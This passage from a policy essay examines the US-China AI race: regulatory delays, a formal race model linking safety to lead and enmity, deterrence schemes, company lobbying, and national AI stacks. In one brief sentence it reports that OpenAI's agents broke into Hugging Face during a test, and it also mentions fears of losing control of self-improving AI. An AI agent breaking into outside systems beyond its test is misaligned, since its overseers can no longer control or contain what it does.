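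Abiri replies that well-designed rules need not slow companies down much, and that China has rules of its own. Since 2023 Chinese developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering a generative model to the public. Baidu, which makes the chatbot ERNIE Bot, waited roughly six months for its assessment. Chinese companies are therefore constrained too. But six months is nearly the whole average gap between the two countries, so a slow review could delay a company by about as long as advocates of racing fear. According to Abiri, most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once regulators had standardised the paperwork.

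Abiri's evidence from other industries is mixed. The US Food and Drug Administration cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. A well-organised regulator can evidently be quick, but a review still delays a drug's arrival on the market. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main catalyst for growth. He presents it as early evidence on AI, but the investors were talking about growth in digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. He concedes that bad rules do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking law after the 2008 financial crisis and raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

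Abiri refutes the claim that any safety rule must make the United States lose its lead. How much a particular rule would reduce that lead depends on its details, and ChinaTalk has tried to estimate this for two kinds of rule.

If the government required American companies to test models for six more months before release, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer for new models to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers gain about six months by following American ones. The two delays would roughly cancel out, and American companies could keep working on their next models during the testing.

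A limit on compute would set American companies back more, though less than one might think, because each step up in ability takes several times as much compute as the one before. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, and each of those four doublings is worth the same, an American company that gave up half its compute would lose a little over three months.

The weakness in this reasoning is that a release delay helps only to the extent that Chinese developers copy American models. Anthropic believes, on early evidence, that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If such measures hold, the American lead should grow. But American companies would then lose some of that lead by delaying a later release, because the delay would slow Chinese developers less.

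### A model of the race

A simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) helps to show why a close race might be dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions hold a team back, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its probability of avoiding disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of disaster.

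Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity*. At enmity 0 it does not mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is a numerical measure of the belief that a Chinese victory would be worse than the risks of haste.

Now suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. To overtake the leader, the second team must cut its own safety below the leader's by more than the size of the lead. The most it can hope for is therefore the leader's safety minus the lead, which is its chance of success if it just manages to win. If it accepts defeat, it gets the leader's safety times (1 − enmity). Cutting corners pays only when

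leader's safety − lead > leader's safety × (1 − enmity),

which is the same as saying that the leader's safety is greater than the lead divided by enmity. The leader can be as safe as that and still win. If it is any safer, the second team will find it worthwhile to overtake. So:

**leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.**

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the race ends in disaster four times out of five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4. The second team could then win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because accepting defeat is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to it. Complete safety requires a lead at least as large as the enmity.

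Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

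In the model, lower enmity between teams reduces the risk of disaster in every case. Surprisingly, so does knowing less about rivals, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to take risks. More competitors usually make things worse. With five teams that know everything about each other, the chance of disaster at enmity 1 is 83%. So a comfortable lead over China would not make American companies safe if they were still racing one another.

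Many of the model's assumptions do not hold in real competition. The model has a single finish line, while real companies release a new model every few months and can change course between releases. It assumes that disaster can come only from the winner, after the race is over, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the middle of a test. It treats each team's capabilities as independent, but Chinese developers learn from American models, so a leader that speeds up also pulls its rivals along. It assumes that each side knows exactly how far ahead it is, which no government does. It also assumes that every gain in safety slows a team by the same amount, while Abiri's evidence suggests that the slowdown is often smaller. Teams in the model cannot make agreements. And because the model measures a lead on the same scale as safety, applying it requires estimating how much safety a rival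 must give up to gain seven months, which no one knows how to do. The model is useful for seeing the direction of each effect, but its percentages should not be read as forecasts.

Later models reach opposite conclusions, mainly because they assign different values to disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It defines a state's security as the state's own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This measure leaves out the chance of catastrophe, so a state that pauses alone always comes out less secure.

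In a model by Roussel and colleagues, each state either pauses or races. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which can be worse than losing to the rival. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each will pause out of self-interest. If they fear it somewhat less, both would prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard takes the opportunity to keep racing. The researchers think conditions for a pause are limited at present but improving, because experts and the public increasingly worry about losing control of AI. Some of their evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and employs two of the researchers. Public worry in America is also weak evidence of what leaders in Beijing or Washington would risk.

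### Whether a lead buys time for safety

People who want a large lead over China often want it for safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so they should make the lead as large as possible. The model supports this argument, because in it a leader can take more precautions when its lead is bigger and none when it has no lead.

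A lead over China improves safety only if the United States at some point uses it to slow down, and nobody decides beforehand when that would be. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. Amodei treats a lead as room to slow down, while Sacks considered a lead of six to nine months too small to waste any of it.

Ways of extending the lead can also defeat its purpose. One is to speed up American AI development, including by letting AI improve itself, which many people want time to prepare for. Other measures may increase hostility. In the model, if the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity grows from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. Nobody can measure these quantities for real countries, but holding China back could plausibly increase both the lead and enmity.

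The history of the atomic bomb gives another reason for doubt. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises work by the philosopher Toby Ord on how Soviet spies got past the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that researchers should not leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because rivals would still be close behind, leaving little time. The United States would therefore need to start early if it wants to use its lead for safety.

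### Arms races and deterrence

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Scholars in this field mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole. An arms race is a contest in weapons, and AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the computer. A Chinese model that speeds up the search for new medicines may help Americans too, unlike a new Chinese missile. These scholars do accept the term for military uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, where one side's gain can directly threaten the other. Calling the whole field an arms race applies the same logic to medicine and office software, where the two countries have much less reason to fear each other's success.

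Some of the 43 works use other comparisons, such as the space race, in which the superpowers competed for prestige as well as military strength. Stafford and colleagues use a model that combines arms races with patent races. They find that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, which fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues. They also find that safety work can *increase* risk if it makes a state confident enough to deploy an immature system sooner.

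One plan for managing the rivalry also draws on nuclear history. In the Cold War, neither superpower dared to attack because neither could survive the retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang adapt this logic into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power could attack the other's AI infrastructure, and the threat would deter both from trying to reach superintelligence on their own.

The threat works only if a state notices its rival's project in time and is both able and willing to stop it, and each of these conditions is doubtful. AI capabilities are hard to measure even with access to the model, whereas missiles can be counted from the air. Rendall and colleagues question whether cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine a state bombing data centres, because that would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They can imagine it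 if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, since the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat would be most believable in that situation, but carrying it out would also be most dangerous.

They also fear that a race would make war more likely in other ways. Governments might hand more nuclear decisions to machines, or misjudge the balance of power and fight because each side expected to win. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would raise the stakes in the dispute over the island, which could already lead to war.

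In another work in Hatz's review, Baum and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite kind of deterrence. States would threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacked their essential AI infrastructure, and rival AI powers could then coexist fairly peacefully. The two proposals are hard to combine, because Hendrycks and his co-authors need data centres to be open to attack, so that no one dares to build a superintelligence in them, and Baum and colleagues want to deter such attacks.

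## How AI companies argue from national security

Much of the security argument about AI comes from companies that sell AI. In February 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. In a request posted on the website of NITRD, a federal office for computing research, it asked what would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and spare private companies burdensome rules, so anyone who wanted something from the administration had good reason to present it as a way to beat China. The replies show clearly what the companies wanted, but they are weak evidence of what executives privately believe.

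### What each company asked for

OpenAI made the advantage claim most forcefully. Lehane (2025), its head of global affairs, warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and took DeepSeek's R1 model as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. He also made a dependence claim, arguing that because Beijing could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models, building critical infrastructure on them was as risky as building on equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

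His requests covered nearly everything OpenAI needs. Companies that volunteered to work with the federal government on testing would get protection from state laws on frontier models (*pre-emption*). The federal government would support data centres with loans, tax credits and guaranteed purchases, and could use a national security waiver to speed up their environmental review. It would also use the 1950 Defense Production Act to give data centres priority over other buyers of gas turbines and transformers.

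Lehane even made copyright a security issue. *Fair use* is the American doctrine that permits some uses of protected work without the owner's permission, and OpenAI wanted it to cover AI training. If Chinese developers could train on everything and American companies lost fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over." But a company without fair use can still buy licences. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reports that more than 400 Hollywood figures asked for licensing, and its columnist found it absurd that paying for data would lose the race. Licences might be expensive and slow to negotiate, but given the American advantage in compute, it is hard to believe that the expense and delay alone would decide the outcome.

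Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) contains a milder claim about advantage and many of the same requests, including pre-emption, more energy and access to copyrighted material. On exports, Google wanted "balanced" controls. It complained that the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers, including Google. The company also connected older business disputes to national security. For example, it asked the patent office to keep reviewing doubtful patents because foreign owners could use them to block American AI. It wanted the government to rely less on "insecure legacy vendors", some of which compete with Google for federal contracts.

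Google also wrote that developers should not be responsible for what customers do with their models. This position suits developers but is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is dangerous. If misuse could cause a catastrophe, someone needs a reason to prevent it, and the developer is often the only one able to.

Anthropic (2025) argued from both the dangers of AI and the advantage of leading in it. It expected AI with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners as early as late 2026 or 2027, and wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. It thought developers should have to test for critical security risks if evidence showed that such risks existed. It also asked for tighter chip export controls "to widen the U.S. AI lead". These would cover the H20, which Nvidia sold to China, and lower the number of Nvidia H100 chips that many other countries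 could order without review from 1,700, worth about $40 million.

The rest of Anthropic's list resembles its competitors'. Anthropic wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and AI in every federal job that involves text, images, audio or video. It presented the second request as a way to improve government, but the request would also make the government an enormous customer for companies like Anthropic.

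Most of Meta's submission, which the company gave to Platformer, defended open-weight models as essential to beating China. Meta argued that export controls on these models would leave DeepSeek to set the standard for the world and would embed "authoritarian values" in its technology. Meta also asked Trump to issue an executive order declaring AI training fair use. The company had made the security case for openness before DeepSeek became famous. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) announced that American security agencies could use Meta's Llama models. Platformer pointed out that researchers had also used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. American open models may still spread American influence, but their developer cannot make democratic values a condition of use.

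Nvidia's version of the national security argument favours the widest possible use of AI. In July 2026, amid reports that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The 25 original signatories, including Meta and Microsoft, argued that leadership depends on spreading AI through factories, hospitals and farms, and that no single frontier model will decide it. They also argued that companies that can download a model need not fear becoming dependent on one provider. Everyone who runs a downloaded model needs chips, which Nvidia sells. The same reasoning supports selling chips widely abroad, since on this view a country that builds on American hardware adds to American leadership.

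Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, wrote that the companies missing from the letter were "far more interesting" than those on it, according to The Next Web. His company built its business on open models, so he has an interest too, but his remark was a jibe at Anthropic and he offered no security argument.

The table sets the companies' requests beside what each stands to gain, given what it sells.

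| Company | Main claims | Main requests | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Advantage, with some dependence | Pre-emption, fair use, tiered chip controls, public finance for infrastructure, voluntary testing | Fewer rules, free training data, cheaper data centres, allied markets with fewer Chinese competitors |
| **Google** | Advantage | Pre-emption, fair use, energy, lighter export rules, open competition for federal contracts | Less liability, more cloud sales at home and abroad |
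| **Anthropic** | Danger and advantage | Government testing, strict chip controls, security for laboratories, energy, federal purchases; in 2026, mandatory testing and action on distillation | Weaker Chinese rivals, protection from copying, government sales |
| **Meta** | Advantage through open models | No export controls on open models, fair use; in 2026, fewer hurdles for open models and no rigid review timetable | Freedom to release models, more developers who build on them |
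| **Nvidia** | Advantage through wide use, with some dependence | No premature restrictions on open models, more compute for start-ups and researchers | More buyers of chips |

At least two of these companies welcomed the Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) praised it that October for linking the American lead to chips, data, talent and energy. Anthropic noted that many of the plan's recommendations matched its own, but still wanted strict export controls and rules requiring developers to disclose more about how they build AI.

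### The charge of self-interest

Abiri contends that the argument for sacrificing regulation to win the AI race survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. Platformer notes that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek's success to justify policies they had been lobbying for before most people had heard of DeepSeek. That success therefore cannot be their original reason for wanting the policies, though it may be a further one. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic also invoked DeepSeek, in its case to interest an administration hostile to talk of "safety" in the risks of AI.

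Critics have made a similar accusation about Anthropic and open models. The Next Web quotes one who thinks the company did not sign Huang's letter because open weights compete with its "corporate economic strategy". Anthropic has an obvious motive, since a free model nearly as good as Claude limits what it can charge.

But a company can profit from a true claim. A drug company makes money by truthfully telling a regulator that its drug works. Regulators require trials because they can't rely on the company's word, and AI companies' claims can also be checked against independent evidence. AISI's tests support much of what Anthropic claimed about its models' cyber abilities. Independent estimates also support Lehane's view that the American lead is not wide, but his claim about copyright has no comparable support.

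In Huang's letter, the signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and open models can supply them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei denied that open models necessarily favour defenders, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Mozilla's experience partly supports him, because the model that helped it fix Firefox was closed. Defenders need access to a good model, but not necessarily its weights. However, the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 gives a hospital or a foreign government a good reason to want its own copy.

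### Positions that cost money or access

One way to test a company's sincerity is to look for cases where its position hurt it.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, which must have cost it revenue, though the decision also brought the publicity that Bruce Schneier complained about. It refused to let the Pentagon, an important customer, use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the refusal led to a conflict between them. It was also the only frontier developer that declined to sign Huang's letter. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), the company's unusual positions have strained its relations with developers, policymakers and partners as it prepares to sell shares to the public.

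The June shutdown hurt Anthropic more, but the company did not choose it. Officials acted partly because they suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to an anonymous source cited in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). Fifteen months earlier, Anthropic had asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights". The government went further by also restricting use of the models, but a company that asks the state to treat AI as a strategic asset gives up some control over how the state does so.

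OpenAI has also made sacrifices by delaying and limiting Astra, although it paused some of its training only after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its position on open models is harder to interpret. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI as warning against distillation and supporting open models only within a national framework, which the company had not explained. OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first but did so within days, and a later version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists both. The letter defends distillation as a normal technique and objects only to "unlawful efforts" to extract value from closed models, so OpenAI could sign it without contradicting itself. OpenAI also gave up little by signing, because the letter does not oblige anyone to release a model.

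Meta gave Llama away while its rivals earned more by selling access. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, explains that this was a sacrifice but also gave Meta influence over other developers. Meta's position has since changed more than once. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta might have to be careful about which models it opened, according to Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that early in 2026 the company withheld the weights of its model Muse Spark on safety grounds. In August it promised to open a version of Muse Spark, and Zuckerberg published a long essay in favour of openness.

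Zuckerberg may have decided that the risk was acceptable after all. But by then Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and openness was a way to stand out. He also opposed a rigid government timetable for reviewing models. Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* says that flexible rules for open models would help Meta compete with both companies. According to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* (2026), he supported keeping chip controls on China. That position does Meta little harm because the company buys such chips and does not depend on selling them to China.

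Google's submission and Nvidia's letter include nothing that would clearly cost either company money. Google comes closest when it asks the government to keep existing limits on how security agencies use AI, and Nvidia comes closest when it welcomes more competition in chips.

By this test, Anthropic has the strongest record of acting on its stated beliefs against its own interests, and OpenAI and Meta have clearly weaker records. But the test measures sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong about China or open models. It is also unfair to companies whose beliefs are profitable. Nvidia's executives may honestly think that wide sales make America safer, but they would say the same if they did not. Consistency is not a much better guide. Anthropic has held the same view of open weights for years, but it has sold closed models throughout, so nobody has seen what it would say if its interests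 changed.

### Safety and American supremacy

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* grants that Anthropic is sincere but criticizes it on different grounds. It accepts that frontier models could be catastrophically misused and that democratic governments need to secure them. It objects that Anthropic merges the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety governance with the claim that the United States and its laboratories must keep a decisive lead over China.

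The essay calls this combination "analytically unstable". The more catastrophic the danger Anthropic describes, the stronger the case for denying China chips and models. But denying them gives Beijing more reason to see American laboratories as part of a military effort and safety standards as a way to exclude Chinese companies. Each government then draws its own laboratories closer to the state, and both countries may end up less secure.

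Anthropic's texts contain a reasonable answer, although they weren't written in reply to the essay. American law can make American developers test their models, but it can't make a Chinese developer do so. Anthropic reported in its submission that R1 answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. It conceded that R1 was not yet capable enough to be a direct security threat, but a later model might be. Slowing China's progress through chip controls then substitutes for safety rules that Washington cannot impose. Amodei's view that a lead gives room to slow down also connects the two claims.

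Anthropic's requests also distinguish safety from American supremacy more clearly than the objection implies. In July 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A company that cared only about an American lead would have little reason to want this, since the rule would slow American developers too. He also dismissed a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors from its home market. Anthropic called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that protectionist bans would not address its most serious security concerns. His other two requests, for tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation, are less revealing, because a company seeking safety, American supremacy or profit would have reason to make them.

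This answers the logical part of the objection, since a person can consistently want both safety rules and an American lead, and can say which measure serves which aim. It does less to answer the political part. Officials in Beijing see a company that wants to widen the American lead and supplies models for classified work. The Cairo Review also mentions reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Those officials have little reason to treat the company's safety proposals as neutral, whatever its intentions. Anthropic could reply that an unsafe Chinese model would be worse than the Chinese government's distrust. The strength of that reply depends on whether Beijing would cooperate on safety if Washington eased the pressure, which Anthropic's submission does not discuss.

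As an alternative, the essay points to a recent proposal by OpenAI's Lehane that the United States use its lead to build a global body for AI safety, perhaps with China as a member. The body would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But in March 2025, Lehane had proposed placing China in a group of countries "prohibited from accessing democratic AI systems". His newer proposal also starts from an American lead, and differs from Anthropic's position mainly in offering China something in return for accepting common rules.

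## What a national AI stack is

The companies' requests to Washington ranged from gas turbines to copyright because an AI service needs all of these things. Engineers call a set of technologies that build on one another a *stack*. A *national AI stack* is the set of layers needed to make and use AI, from power stations to the program on a user's screen, treated as one national system. No country has every layer, not even the United States, although the phrase suggests that a country either has a stack or lacks one. Some suppliers are also much harder to replace than others.

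### The layers

| Layer | Who leads now | How hard a supplier is to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | No single supplier; China generates the most electricity | Slow, because power stations and grid connections take years |
| Minerals | China, above all in refining | Slow, because other countries have deposits but few refineries |
| Chip design | The United States, mainly Nvidia | Hard, though Google and others design their own |
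| Chip manufacture | Taiwan, with Dutch machines and mostly South Korean memory | Hardest of all |
| Data centres and cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google; Alibaba and Huawei in China | Moderate for anyone who can get chips |
| Data | Nobody overall; each government holds records that no one else has | Easy for public text, impossible for unique records |
| Models | The United States, then China | Easy for ordinary work, hard at the frontier |
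| Applications | American companies in office software, many others elsewhere | Moderate, and harder the longer staff have used them |
| Standards | International bodies on paper, large American companies in practice | Slow, because many products depend on them |

Making advanced chips depends on a handful of companies. TSMC makes nearly all the best AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. It prints the finest circuits with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make almost all the fast memory these chips need. A competitor to TSMC would have to spend tens of billions of dollars on a plant and then practise for years before most of its chips worked.

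In chip design, Nvidia's strength comes partly from CUDA, the software that programmers use to run their work on its chips. Anyone who leaves Nvidia has to adapt that work to another system. Google has shown that this is possible by training its models on chips it designed. But a government that fears the US government gains nothing by switching from Nvidia to Google, because both are American. The relevant difficulty for such a government is replacing American suppliers with ones from another country.

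Minerals give China similar leverage over the United States. China refines most of the world's rare earths and nearly all its gallium, which chipmakers and electronics companies use. By July 2026 Washington had signed more than 28 agreements on critical minerals to reduce its reliance on China, according to IANS' *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The agreements won't reduce that reliance until the mines and refineries are built.

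Models get the most political attention, yet they are among the easier parts of the stack to replace. A programmer can often send an application's requests to a different model after a few weeks of testing, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. An application can be harder to replace. A tax office that has used one company's software for ten years would have to convert its records and retrain its staff to switch.

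Standards make the other layers harder to change. If a government writes its purchasing rules around one country's security standards, that country's products will fit the rules best for years.

### Three meanings of the phrase

When American officials talk about the national stack, they usually mean a product for export. The United States sells the layers together, and other countries come to rely on American companies for chips, models and updates. The United States doesn't have to make everything itself, and many of the chips come from Taiwan.

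In China the phrase fits a different aim, self-sufficiency in every layer. A self-sufficient country could keep making and running AI if all foreign suppliers stopped selling to it. This is by far the most expensive of the three aims, because the country must match the best foreign company in every layer or accept something worse.

Most other governments can afford neither, so they aim to control a few layers. They may choose a layer that gives them leverage, as the Netherlands has through ASML, whose machines every frontier chipmaker needs. Or they may choose one for protection, such as by owning enough computers to keep hospitals and tax offices running in a crisis. These two goals can require quite different investments.

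*Sovereign AI* here means AI that a state can run and govern without another state's permission, whatever parts of the stack it owns. A country that makes no chips can get much of this independence from an open-weight model. A country could also control a vital layer of the stack, as the Netherlands does, and still rent all its models from companies in California.

*Digital sovereignty* is a wider and vaguer term that covers data, cloud services and online platforms as well as AI. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, an issue brief from a Washington think tank, calls the topic "still poorly defined". Its examples include laws that keep data inside a country and public purchasing that favours domestic companies. A state can require hospitals to store records within its borders and still depend on a foreign company to process them.

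Sellers have an interest in blurring these terms. When the Commerce Department invited companies to assemble export packages in April 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised to share "a trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world". In the same statement, he spoke of "cementing America's position as the indispensable engine" of its partners' AI (International Trade Administration, *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026). A buyer with an indispensable foreign supplier does not have sovereign AI in the sense above.

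### The American export programme

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which called for industry groups to assemble "full-stack AI export packages". The law firm Steptoe (2025) links this to the plan's concern that other countries might otherwise turn to America's rivals. The same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which aimed to secure America's "continued technological dominance" and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The Commerce Department had 90 days to create the American AI Exports Program. It launched the programme on the deadline, 21 October, but at first only asked companies for their views.

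Kratsios has said the government wanted bundles because foreign governments, particularly in poorer countries, struggle to navigate what American companies offer, while Chinese companies sell simple, ready-to-use packages. *Promoting the Stack*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that a country that buys everything from chips to applications has little left to build, although the administration also wants allies to build on American technology.

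The call for proposals ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026, after what Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described as delays and some confusion. The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A *consortium* is a group of companies that offers a package together, and an American company has to lead it. The package must cover five layers:

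1. hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networks and cloud services
2. systems for preparing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security for the models and systems
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

Energy is optional and minerals do not appear, so a "full stack" in this programme is shorter than the one in the table above.

The department presumes that the hardware is American enough if at least 51% of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. This threshold is hard to meet for servers whose most expensive parts come from Taiwan and South Korea. But the department can approve a package that falls short of it or reject one that meets it.

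American people or companies must own and control at least 51% of the entity that holds a model's intellectual property. The department is more flexible about open-weight models. A French one, for example, could qualify if a suitable American company adapted, secured and supported it. The department excludes open-weight models from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China. Companies from those countries also cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners. Applicants must disclose any hardware from such companies, perhaps because the department knows how hard it is to build a data centre without Chinese parts.

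Foreign companies can play a larger part through the national champions initiative, which Kratsios presented at an AI summit in India in early 2026. Under the April rules, a *National Champion Enterprise* is a foreign company that supplies the models or the largest share of the hardware in a package for its own country. A French developer could therefore be the champion in a package for France but not in one for Poland. The Commerce Secretary must also find that the company's participation serves the American national interest. The press has since used the phrase for American companies. For instance, the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* applied it to the companies about to join the programme as sellers.

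Selected consortia get introductions to foreign governments, priority when officials review export licences, and referrals to federal lenders. Trump's order also listed loans, guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance, but the department does not promise any consortium a licence or a loan. The main lender is the Export-Import Bank. It started an initiative called ExportAI in May, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). IAPS calculated in 2025 that the bank could lend about $100 billion more before reaching its legal limit. IAPS still thought that federal money would add little to what American companies can raise themselves, though it might influence where and how they build.

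The department received 78 applications, three times as many as it had expected. It had planned to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal, which would have meant September for most of the last applicants, but it named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. According to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, 19 companies lead these consortia, and several lead more than one. By then the department had renamed the programme American SI Exports, for "Super Intelligence". The new name does not mean that the packages contain AI more capable than any human. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes Salesforce's package as business software that runs on the company's own cloud, with its own and other companies' models.

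Selection puts a package on a menu that American diplomats show to foreign buyers, but it does not guarantee a sale. The department also said it would open applications on 30 November to groups formed for a single deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the buyer wants. The department seems to have accepted that many buyers do not want a full stack.

On 23 November the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement with Qatar, under which it will authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. The department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) does not mention the export packages, and the agreement resembles earlier ones with other Gulf states. The deal is therefore poor evidence that the programme is producing sales.

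It is uncertain whether the programme will change anything. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. A sale by Microsoft to a rich ally would be weak evidence that the programme works, since Microsoft already sells to rich allies. A sale in a poorer country that American companies had ignored, and that had a Chinese offer, would be better evidence. Even there, there may be too little demand. The Institute for Progress (IFP) cites a reportedly stalled data centre in Kenya, planned by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, as a reason to offer smaller packages.

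### China's own stack

Chinese leaders have wanted to depend less on foreign technology for decades, and American chip controls have made this more urgent. The state has invested in chipmakers through a series of national funds since 2014, the third of which was set up in 2024 and has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In 2022 the government told state-owned companies, in a directive known as Document 79, to replace foreign software in their office and business systems by 2027. It has also created customers for Chinese chips by discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's.

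Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes them. SMIC cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines because the Dutch government, under American pressure, does not allow their sale to China. It has to print fine circuits in several passes with older machines, which costs more and spoils more chips. Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking larger numbers of them together. That uses more electricity, which China has in abundance. Huawei must also persuade programmers to switch from CUDA to its own software.

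The demand for American chips suggests that China still has far to go in making its own. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had received requests to send more than 3.4 million advanced chips to Chinese companies and had approved over 800,000. These figures come from documents that a congressional committee released, as summarised in Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*, which relies on The New York Times. The requests may overstate demand, because sellers may ask for more than they expect to ship. Still, it would be odd to seek permission to send China millions of foreign chips if Chinese ones were as good and plentiful. Nvidia has since stopped shipping its H200 chips to China, so Chinese companies may have to rely on Huawei sooner than they would like.

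China is much stronger in the layers on either side of chips. It has the electricity, the refineries, large cloud companies, and models that trail the American frontier by months. For now it is self-sufficient in most layers but depends on other countries for the chip layer, which is the hardest to replace.

Talk of two competing stacks understates how much China's approach abroad differs from the American one. The Atlantic Council describes Beijing as offering developing countries open-source technology, in contrast to closed American technology. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, also have commercial reasons for publishing their models' weights. They are short of chips, and users who download a model run it on their own chips.

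An open-weight model creates weaker dependence than an American package does. The Chinese government cannot switch off a copy of Kimi K3 running in Nairobi, and the developer cannot charge for its use. China can still gain influence over those who build on its models, and the models' answers may reflect Chinese political censorship. But the copy in Nairobi may run on Nvidia chips, in which case China and the United States have each supplied part of the stack. The American packages are meant partly to prevent this mixture. IAPS notes that a full package encourages countries that buy American hardware to run American models on it. Huawei is expanding in Europe and Latin America, where it could offer the lower layers of the stack alongside Chinese models.

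### What a buyer of an American package owns

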